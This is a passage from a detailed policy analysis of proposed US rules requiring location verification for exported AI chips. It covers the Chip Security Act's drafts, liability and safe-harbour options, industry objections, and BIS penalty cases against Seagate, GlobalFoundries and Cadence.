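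The 12-month condition would be useful for chips because it would stop a firm from installing a feature after diversion has come to light and then claiming credit. The health law also forbids the department from increasing a fine because an organisation lacked the recognised practices. Chipmakers would probably want the same assurance. Without it, BIS could treat the absence of location checks as a sign of carelessness, which would make a voluntary scheme effectively mandatory.

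The evidence that the health law changed behaviour is no stronger than the evidence for Ohio's. The law requires the department to consider good practices but does not specify how much they should reduce a penalty, and the department has not published a scale of reductions. A hospital deciding whether to spend more on security therefore cannot calculate how much the law would save it. Chipmakers have the same problem with BIS's existing credit for compliance programmes, and a fixed percentage would solve it.

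## The case for requiring verification and keeping liability in full

The government could make location checks a condition of export and keep every existing penalty, rather than offer chipmakers legal protection (a safe harbour) in exchange for the checks. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025, would do this. Congress had not passed it by 5 December 2026, but lawmakers were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

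### The supporters' argument

Supporters think that a firm selling sensitive goods should be able to account for them after the sale. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that exporting advanced chips requires "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, described it as "scaling up best security practices", apparently because he thinks careful firms should do these checks anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, argued that the bill would make American chips harder to steal. Their statements appear in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

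Supporters also point to smugglers who have evaded older safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. In another, announced by the Justice Department on 25 March 2026, prosecutors alleged a plot to send China restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. A dummy server might fool an inspector who counts machines, but it could not respond to a signal meant for the missing chip. Such cases support better checks, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a firm that runs those checks should keep its liability.

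None of the three lawmakers mentioned a safe harbour, but their position implies an objection to one. If tracking chips is a basic duty, a firm that does it earns only permission to export. Similarly, under federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not by itself exempt a carmaker from common-law liability for a defective car. Immunity could also weaken a chipmaker's other precautions, because a firm that could no longer be fined for a customer's diversion would have less reason to visit a suspicious data centre or turn down a doubtful order.

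Requiring every American exporter to run checks would also prevent any of them from gaining an advantage over the others by avoiding the legal risk that alerts bring. The government would not have to offer immunity in exchange for cooperation. This is probably the best argument for a requirement over a safe harbour, although foreign chipmakers outside the reach of US law could still gain that advantage.

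Even with liability kept in full, a chipmaker that neither knew of a customer's diversion nor avoided learning about it would face little risk, and BIS could still count good compliance toward a lower penalty. Supporters can reasonably say that an honest firm already has most of the protection it needs.

According to the preamble to Huizenga's original May 2025 bill, the *Chip Security Act*, better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Chipmakers would gain sales in return for verification, and the penalties would stay the same.

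### A new violation for shipping without a check

On 28 June 2026 Huizenga rewrote the bill as an amendment to the House's defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that firms export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chips to a "destination of concern", meaning an arms-embargoed country or another that Commerce names.

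Commerce could accept mechanisms that are not features of the chip, such as periodic audits of the data centre, timed signals from a trusted server, or regular attestations from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Attestations would suit a US cloud provider with data centres abroad. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and firms.

Any breach of these rules would violate ECRA. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 million of accelerators to an honest data centre in Malaysia but omits the required mechanism, and nobody diverts any chips. The firm would still be liable for a civil penalty of up to $200 million, and BIS would presumably apply the same strict liability as it does to other unlawful exports. Under present law, the sale would be lawful with the right licence.

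The amendment would therefore make some of a chipmaker's legal risk depend on its own conduct rather than its customer's. BIS often struggles to prove what a seller knew about a buyer, but it could easily prove that a chipmaker shipped a chip without an approved mechanism. The original bill also required location checks but did not expressly make a breach an ECRA violation, so the penalties for ignoring the requirement were less clear.

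Suppose the chipmaker includes the mechanism, runs it properly and files every report on time, and the Malaysian customer diverts the chips anyway. The amendment would not make the chipmaker liable for the diversion, but it also would not grant immunity, create a defence or reduce a penalty. The chipmaker's liability would depend on the existing rules on knowledge, red flags and aiding a violation.

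A harder case arises if smugglers defeat the mechanism. BIS could argue that the mechanism never allowed "reliable verification", so the chipmaker broke the rule on the day it shipped the chips. The chipmaker could reply that the amendment calls only for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Commerce could avoid this dispute by approving particular mechanisms in advance. A firm that used an approved mechanism would then have met the export condition, even if the mechanism later failed.

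Several limits narrow the new liability:

- The requirement would not apply to a company that only fabricates chips. A foundry such as TSMC would be exempt when it made another firm's design, while a company that designed and made its own chips would not.
- Consumer graphics chips, ordinary central processors and network switches fall outside the requirement, as do chips in the United States.
- Commerce would not have to require a kill switch, a geofence or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware.
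- Commerce could waive the requirement if it placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and met a further test concerning foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

A foundry could still have to supply information. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary details from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. The original bill would have let Commerce demand these details only from firms that held a licence or other export authorisation. A firm that ignored a demand would presumably violate ECRA too.

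The clause preserving BIS's other powers leaves room for a safe harbour. It provides that nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to limit any other enforcement authority, but it does not forbid Commerce to limit its own penalties by choice. The amendment also directs Commerce to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms, without specifying the incentives. Commerce might offer easier exports to certain countries, an option on which it would have to report to Congress, but a fixed penalty reduction could also qualify. Immunity from criminal prosecution would still need an Act of Congress.

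Firms would have few ways to challenge Commerce's decisions in court, because the amendment would carry over ECRA's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce would have to consult the public before issuing its rule. ECRA's confidentiality provision would also apply, which should make firms somewhat more willing to hand over data about their customers.

The government's forecast suggests that the bill would not lead to many more fines. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the version that the committee approved in March, predicts that BIS would deny more licences and that more people would then face penalties for breaking export law. But it expects "very few additional people and entities" to be affected, and federal revenue to change by less than $500,000 over about ten years. A single large settlement would be many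 times that amount. However, the estimate covers only the effect of licence denials and does not discuss violations that the new checks might reveal.

### What a firm would have to report

The reporting duty has changed more than any other part of the bill that affects liability. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the relevant parts of the committee's March text, which came between the original bill and the June amendment.

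| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Must Commerce require reports? | Yes | Yes | No, but it may |
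| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A check that fails to rule out illegal diversion, including through tampering | A check that fails to rule out illegal diversion, including through tampering |

*Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, from the House Select Committee on China, summarises the original bill as placing the duty on chipmakers. The bill itself placed it on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export, reexport or transfer the chips. A chip designer that sold to an American server maker might have escaped the duty, because the server maker would have been the exporter. The June amendment leaves Commerce to clarify who must report.

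Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia stop responding. Under the original bill, the chipmaker would have had to decide whether the loss of contact was "credible information" that someone had moved them. It might have concluded that a power cut was just as likely and reported nothing. If Commerce adopted the rule that the June amendment allows, the loss of contact alone would trigger a report, unless the firm could explain or fix it within a reasonable time.

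This would spare the chipmaker a difficult judgment, because it could report that 500 chips had failed a check without accusing its customer of anything. It would also lose most of its freedom to wait before reporting. Commerce would have to decide how long a "reasonable time" is. A one-week deadline might produce thousands of reports caused by broken network cables, while a six-month deadline would give a smuggler time to install the chips in China and train a model on them.

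The June trigger also covers fewer destinations. Under the original bill, a licence holder would have had to report if it learned that its chips had moved from the approved site in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Thailand. The June trigger covers only illegal diversion to a destination of concern, which would not include Thailand unless Commerce named it. Smugglers often send goods through a third country first, so investigators could lose some early leads.

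Giving chipmakers time to repair a failed check could also conflict with the ban on servicing chips they know have been diverted. A chipmaker that sent new firmware to the 500 silent chips might be making the kind of repair the amendment is meant to allow, or it might be illegally servicing diverted goods. The amendment does not resolve this conflict, but Commerce could by giving firms standing permission for such repairs.

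The amendment also leaves open whether a compulsory report could earn the credit that BIS gives for voluntary self-disclosure. Suppose the report reveals that the firm itself committed a violation, such as making a sale despite an obvious red flag. If BIS refused the credit because the law required the report, the ceiling on the firm's base penalty would be twice as high as for a voluntary disclosure. The new duty would then deprive honest firms of a discount they can earn today.

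### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The day before, the advocacy group FDD Action had urged members to support the bill as a way to make manufacturers detect and prevent smuggling (*Action Alert*, 2026). Unanimous votes are unusual for bills that impose new duties on a major industry, but by then the bill gave Commerce more time and more choice of mechanisms than the original version.

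Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Huizenga submitted his June text as an amendment to the House version, but that did not guarantee a vote on it. The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described reports that senators would add the Chip Security Act to their own version. Senators reportedly also planned to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

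The bills gained new momentum in November. The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction in US Congress* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's support matters because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

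The bills could still fail, or change again before a final vote. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. This advocate's estimate covers the bills as a group, so the Chip Security Act might not be among those that pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

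Even if the bill passed quickly, enforcement would take time. If the June text became law in late December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report in July 2027, a proposed rule in September and a final rule in December. Commerce could later require stronger mechanisms, but Rehman calculates from similar deadlines in the March text that these might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The requirement would also apply only when a firm exports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad until they were next transferred.

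Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and that an operator could move evidence before a scheduled visit. Commerce could require surprise inspections in its rule. Otherwise, a chipmaker might comply fully by paying for audits that a smuggler could pass with dummy servers.

### Rewards for whistleblowers and private lawsuits

Other proposals would increase a firm's exposure by making violations harder to hide. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, uses the same range for its whistleblower awards. On a penalty of $252.5 million, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay, a whistleblower could receive about $25 million to $76 million.

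Such awards would make BIS more likely to find out about violations, without changing what is illegal or raising the maximum fine. At present, a manager who ignores an alert about missing chips has to worry mainly about BIS asking for the records. With awards, the manager would also have to worry that any engineer, salesperson or distributor who had seen the alert might report it. Awards could work especially well alongside location checks, which produce dated alerts that are much better evidence than a rumour about a customer.

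Whistleblowers could also push firms to report suspected problems sooner, because a firm can lose the credit for voluntary disclosure if an employee's tip has already led BIS to open an inquiry.

The awards might nevertheless draw attention to the wrong companies. A shell company that bought chips in Singapore and sold them to China may vanish before it pays a fine, so an award of 30% of its penalty could be worth nothing, whereas an American chipmaker can pay. Informants would therefore have more to gain from evidence that the chipmaker knew about the diversion than from evidence against the smuggler, even when the smuggler was far more to blame.

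Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in June 2025 letting private parties sue on the government's behalf. The best-known American model is the False Claims Act, under which someone who knows that a contractor has cheated the government can sue and keep part of the money recovered. The government may take over the lawsuit, but if it declines, the person who sued can usually continue.

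Private lawsuits would reduce BIS's control over enforcement. The agency can currently close a weak case with a warning letter or decline to fine a cooperative firm. A private plaintiff who would receive a share of the penalty would have little reason to be lenient. Private suits could help if BIS lacked the staff to pursue a serious case, but they could also force a chipmaker to defend itself in court over a few hundred chips that had only lost their network connection.

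Private lawsuits would also complicate any safe harbour that BIS created by itself, because a promise of lower penalties in BIS proceedings might not bind a court hearing a private claim. Unless Congress extended the protection to those claims, chipmakers would give it much less weight.

### Whether more liability would discourage checking

Critics of heavier liability can reply that it may discourage firms from looking for diversion. Bigger penalties and more informants make it riskier for a chipmaker to know that a customer is diverting chips, so without a requirement, it could choose never to install the checks. Whistleblower awards alone might therefore make voluntary verification less attractive.

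A requirement removes that option, but a firm could still choose how closely to check for diversion. If Commerce accepted both an annual audit and a monthly location check, a cautious lawyer might recommend the audit because it would produce fewer alerts. The firm could also run the location check as rarely as the rule allowed. Commerce could limit this by setting a minimum frequency and requiring stronger mechanisms in countries where diversion is common.

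Banks must report suspicious transactions or face penalties. Federal law protects them from private lawsuits over those reports, but not from government enforcement. Their experience suggests that the government can require reporting without forgiving violations. But banks often file reports on doubtful transactions mainly to protect themselves, which suggests that firms under pressure may report too much.

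Chipmakers could do the same. At one false alert a month per thousand chips, a million chips would produce 12,000 a year, about eight times the number of end-use checks BIS makes. Allowing time to check alerts and make repairs would keep many of them from reaching the agency. But the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add work for only about ten full-time employees, and that covers writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress.

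Congress could reduce both problems without giving firms immunity for diversion. It could borrow one element of the presumption of due diligence and provide that a timely report of a failed check does not by itself prove knowledge of a violation. BIS could still penalise a chipmaker that ignored a red flag, kept supplying a suspicious customer or shipped without the required mechanism, but chipmakers would have less reason to fear reporting a failed check.

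## The chipmakers' case against a requirement

The chip industry has publicly objected mainly to the requirement itself, not to the penalties behind it. In March 2026 John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade association for American chip companies, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), he also warned that rushed legislation could damage trust in American chips, and said that companies already help the government detect diversion. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law have made the security case against a requirement in more detail.

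### Smugglers, resellers and the original seller

The industry first argues that smugglers commit the offence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed the smuggling was happening further down the supply chain, after manufacturers had built Nvidia's chips into computers for data centres and cloud providers. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a common method. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears. The chipmaker may have done nothing wrong, and fining it would not punish the smuggler.

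Export law already largely reflects this, and the Chip Security Act would penalise a chipmaker for choosing to leave out a check, not for the smuggler's offence.

The better reply is that the chip's designer may be able to check a shell company more cheaply than anyone else, since the company will not police itself and BIS cannot visit every data centre. IAPS research suggests that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million, according to Transformer, and that the checks would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 each a year. At that rate, 500 servers would cost only $12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 500 H100 chips. Neither figure covers the staff needed to investigate alerts.

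A related claim is that sellers lose track of their goods after several resales. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, found this among makers of chip-manufacturing tools. Some "had no idea where [the machines] were after multiple points of sale", he said in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*. Accelerators are much smaller than most of these machines, so they should be even easier to lose.

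But Miller called for governments to require more tracking. He said the toolmakers had little incentive to track machines through several buyers because they often faced no direct legal liability. He also expected companies to be open to the idea, since they already want to know who their customers are selling to.

The industry's case is stronger when the chips have not been moved and the concern is who uses them. When a senator asked about cloud companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military, Huang said that the end users were "not my customers". A location check would not identify those users. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, a chip in a Singapore server could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company that is training an AI model. The cloud provider is better placed than the chipmaker to find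 out who is using the chip.

### Security holes and untested features

Chipmakers sell the same products at home and abroad, so a flaw in a compulsory feature could affect American users too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers might learn the location of chips in military or government systems, or use the feature to disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw as long as they remained in service. The extra components and processing could also slow the chips slightly, which would matter to a company training a large model on many thousands of them.

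Nvidia made a broader argument in August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It said any built-in means of disabling a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

That is a good argument against kill switches, but a location check does not need a kill switch. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) pointed out that the bill would not have required them even then. The Senate version did tell officials to study ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work, which the Center saw as a possible first step. Supporters have overstated their reply, too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly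 forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but the wording it cites only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them, so a firm could still add one.

A location check could still have bugs, and attackers could probe for them because the check responds to outside signals. A chipmaker can usually fix faulty firmware with an update, but an update can't fix a flaw in the circuitry. This risk is a reason to let outside experts test the feature before Commerce requires it. It is a weaker reason to oppose the whole June 2026 version of the bill, because that version would also accept audits and company attestations, which add nothing to the chip.

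The objection that the technology is "untested" is weaker than it was. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and by the following November it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Reuters reported that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

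Google controls the buildings that house its chips, and most users of Fleet Intelligence presumably want it to work, whereas a smuggler would have physical possession of the chip and a strong reason to fake the result. In July 2025, trade associations asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before it legislated, which still seems a fair request for checks that must withstand smugglers. The deadline is less of a problem now that it is a year instead of the original 180 days. Major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, but IAPS thinks a firmware-based system could be ready in as little as six months.

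### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compare these proposals to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the early 1990s. Clipper encrypted phone calls and data, but the government held copies of the keys. Each call carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that would let investigators recover the key to that conversation. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T exposed a serious flaw in the design. Only one commercial phone contained the chip, according to the Center, and political support for it collapsed.

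The researcher Matt Blaze found a way to lock the government out of the Clipper chip's backdoor. The chip accepted any access field with a valid 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed, then hold an encrypted conversation that investigators could not read. The Center incorrectly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

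The equivalent today would be a smuggler who makes a chip that is in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people will cheat a check on hardware they own than that the check will expose honest customers to hackers.

The comparison with Clipper fails because Clipper was built to give investigators access to private conversations, while a timed location check shows which chip replied and roughly how far away it could be. The chip needs a secret key to sign its reply, but the government does not need a copy. An audit of a data centre has even less in common with Clipper.

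The comparison with the Clipper chip is stronger on trust. The Clinton administration made Clipper voluntary for private companies. It bought Clipper phones for the government and offered easier exports for products with the technology, but few other customers wanted a phone that American officials could tap. This is an awkward precedent for a chip safe harbour, which would also reward firms for adopting a voluntary feature that does little for the buyer.

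### Trust among foreign buyers

Foreign customers might see a tracked chip as an instrument of the American government. TechNet, another technology trade group, says the bill raises concerns about data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders. ITI (2025), which also represents technology companies, told Congress in a September 2025 letter that chip tracking and other proposed restrictions could hold back the adoption of American AI technology worldwide. Huang has acknowledged that some customers and countries may refuse Fleet Intelligence.

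Neither Neuffer nor the Center estimates how many sales chipmakers would lose under a requirement. China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips is weak evidence of what buyers elsewhere would do, since Beijing also wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Buyers would also need a good alternative to switch to, and Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind its American competitors in quality and scale. Partner countries might welcome verification if it brought them larger shipments, as the bill's supporters hope.

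Nvidia itself has since undercut this argument. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia evidently thinks it can impose location checks on these customers without losing too many of them, or that doing nothing would hurt it more in Washington.

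ITI would distinguish Nvidia's decision from a law. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* reports that ITI accepted in March 2026 that companies can have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location, but said a government mandate would give the impression of deepening American control. The distinction may mean little to a cloud company in Malaysia. It would be giving the US government the same information either way, because Nvidia's tool lets customers prove the location of their chips for BIS audits.

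### Whether screening customers is enough

The industry also argues that chipmakers already take proper care. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that a global team at Nvidia evaluates sales, carries out due diligence and looks for red flags. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after shipment. On this view, a firm that screens its customers properly and acts on warnings has done its part, and "no company alone can stop smuggling".

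Nvidia can point out that it stopped supplying Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under suspicion, in June 2025. At the time, BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a notice that a firm needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The government may know more about front companies and foreign spies than any seller can. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not share its concerns with Nvidia.

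But the case does not show that screening worked. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed a month after Commerce investigators asked for its records of sales to the company. According to the committee's Republican majority, Huang told House members in a closed interview on 1 December 2026 that he could not recall or did not know what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, or why the sales had stopped. A chief executive cannot know every customer's file, but Nvidia will need to produce better evidence than this if it wants screening to be the accepted standard.

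Even excellent screening happens mostly before a sale, but much of the smuggling happens afterwards. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By December 2026 he was telling senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Location checks might have given him evidence sooner.

### What this implies for a safe harbour

A voluntary safe harbour would avoid several of the industry's objections. A firm that thought location checks were unsafe, or that its customers would reject them, could decline to install them and keep its present liability. In its 2025 post, Nvidia spoke favourably of "optional software features, controlled by the user". But BIS would have little reason to protect a firm for offering a check that a smuggler could turn off, so the safe harbour would probably have to require something closer to the compulsory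 version that Nvidia is now imposing on neoclouds.

Protection from liability is not part of the industry's main public case. Neither Neuffer, in his statement, nor Huang, in his written testimony to the Senate, asks for it, and Nvidia's 2025 post does not mention it. AMD, Intel or the toolmakers may have raised the idea elsewhere, for instance in comments to BIS.

Chipmakers have plausible reasons not to ask for immunity. If existing screening is good enough, a firm that does it properly should not need immunity. Asking for it would also suggest that the firm expects legal trouble, which would be awkward given Huang's position that Nvidia has complied with the law.

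### How an optional check could become the expected one

A chipmaker might oppose even a voluntary scheme because it could raise the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable firm. The classic American example is the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners had not yet adopted radios, but the appeals court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry might be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

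That case concerned negligence, which is not the test for most export violations, but similar reasoning could affect a chipmaker. If several competitors ran location checks, BIS could decide, when setting a penalty, that a compliance programme without such checks was inadequate for sales to high-risk countries. If a firm had seen a red flag and refused to use a cheap, available check, investigators might call that "willful avoidance of facts".

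Suppose BIS creates a safe harbour in 2027 and a large chipmaker joins it. A smaller competitor stays out because many of its customers keep their servers offline. In 2029 one of those customers diverts 500 chips, and BIS accuses the competitor of ignoring a red flag about the order. Before the safe harbour, the competitor could have said that hardly anyone in the industry checked where chips were after a sale. Now BIS can reply that the government had approved a way to check and offered legal protection to firms that used it.

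Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for customers, and less than a year later made it compulsory for an entire class of them. No law required the change, but Huang was due to appear before Congress the next day. The more chips the tool covers, the harder it is for other firms to tell lawmakers that a requirement is infeasible.

The standard could rise further after a firm has joined the safe harbour. The original Chip Security Act required officials to assess whether chips needed additional mechanisms, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy says could include checks on a chip's workload. A firm that accepted location checks in return for protection might later have to reveal what its customers were computing to keep that protection.

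BIS could ease these fears by copying the health-data law's ban on higher fines for non-adopters, and by promising to keep protecting chips already sold if the standard changed. But neither measure would bind Congress, and the ban would be hard to defend indefinitely, because a careful firm ought to use location checks if they turn out to be cheap and reliable. Chipmakers have a stronger complaint while it is uncertain whether they will, because the first firm to adopt a check could commit its competitors to one that does not work.

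## Penalties for firms' own unlawful shipments, 2023 to 2026

BIS's largest penalties against chip and computer-hardware firms since 2023 were for sales the firms made themselves, not for diversion by a customer. In most of these cases, the firm knew who would receive the goods.

### Seagate's open sales to Huawei

Seagate, a Californian hard-drive maker, kept supplying Huawei after its competitors stopped. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In August 2020 the agency widened its foreign-direct-product rules, so that certain foreign-made goods also needed a licence if the seller knew a listed Huawei company was involved.

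Only two companies besides Seagate could make hard drives, and both announced that they had stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would continue selling to Huawei, and became its only source of hard drives. Seagate then signed a three-year agreement that gave it priority over Huawei's other suppliers. Between January and September 2021, it extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more drives than it otherwise could have.

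BIS (2023) reports that Seagate ordered or caused 429 unlicensed transactions over about 13 months, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. Seagate admitted the conduct and accepted a $300 million penalty, several years of audits and a suspended five-year denial order. BIS called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. The announcement does not mention any voluntary disclosure by Seagate.

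The penalty was about 27% of the value of the drives, far below the legal maximum of roughly $2.2 billion. BIS justified the amount by estimating that it was more than twice Seagate's profits on the sales. Seagate could pay in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. The same percentage would be a weak deterrent for AI accelerators, because a firm with a higher profit margin could pay it and still profit from the unlawful sales.

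### GlobalFoundries and the missing screening check

GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker based in New York state, mistakenly sent 74 shipments of wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make chips, to the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor between February 2021 and October 2022. The wafers were worth about $17.1 million. SJ Semiconductor was linked to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, and BIS had put both on the Entity List in 2020.

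One of GlobalFoundries' customers had chosen SJ Semiconductor to assemble and test chips. GlobalFoundries knew it needed a licence to ship to SJ Semiconductor. Its screening system should have stopped the orders, but it never checked SJ Semiconductor because someone had entered the company's details incorrectly.

GlobalFoundries reported the shipments to BIS, cooperated with the investigation and took remedial measures. It paid $500,000, about 3% of the wafers' value. BIS (2024) attributed the low figure to the firm's disclosure and "extensive cooperation", and used the case to encourage other companies to come forward.

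### Cadence and the military university

Cadence Design Systems, another Californian firm, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design and test chips. In February 2015 BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List. The university reports to China's Central Military Commission and had used American components in supercomputers that US officials believed were involved in nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university until September 2020 under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

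Cadence's staff in China knew that sales to the university would require a licence, because the company's export control officer had emailed employees in both countries to say so on the day of the listing. Three months later the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 an employee told another to recall an internal email and resend it without its reference to the Chinese military. Cadence employees also installed equipment on the university's campus, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

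The compliance staff knew less, because employees in China hid the customer's identity from them. Cadence had only one export control officer at the time, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*. But the customer database contained a clue: it listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, an address that does not exist but resembles 54 Deya Road, which is on the university's campus. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* states that the American legal team found the connection only in September 2020, after a rule change led it to examine customers more closely. Cadence took several years to ask CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, according to Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*.

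Cadence stopped selling to CSCC but then agreed to reassign CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC, and transferred software and chip designs that CSCC had obtained unlawfully. This violated the ban on dealing in goods with knowledge of an earlier violation. A chipmaker that learned of a diversion from a location check could make the same mistake if it cut off the customer but let an associated company take over the customer's support contract.

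BIS charged Cadence with 61 violations, 57 of them for acting with knowledge. For those 57, it relied on Cadence having "reason to know" who the real buyer was, which includes being aware of a high probability that it was that buyer. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed sees the case as a response to members of Congress who criticised BIS in late 2024 for not using the full legal definition of knowledge. BIS also treated employees' knowledge as the firm's, even though the head office found out years later.

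Three of the other charges did not depend on what Cadence knew. Gaps in its systems let Huawei, SMIC and Mikron download software after BIS listed them, although they never received the keys needed to use most of it.

The goods sold or lent to CSCC were worth about $45.3 million. BIS (2025) imposed a $95 million penalty, and Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy in a parallel criminal case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) provides for a $72.5 million fine, forfeiture of $45.3 million and three years' probation. Each agency credited some of what Cadence paid the other, so Cadence's total was just over $140 million, about three times the value of the goods.

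Cadence had not voluntarily disclosed its conduct to prosecutors, but they reduced its fine by 20% from the maximum because it cooperated and improved its compliance programme. It received only partial credit for cooperation because it had failed to volunteer relevant messages or arrange interviews with some employees in China.

### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

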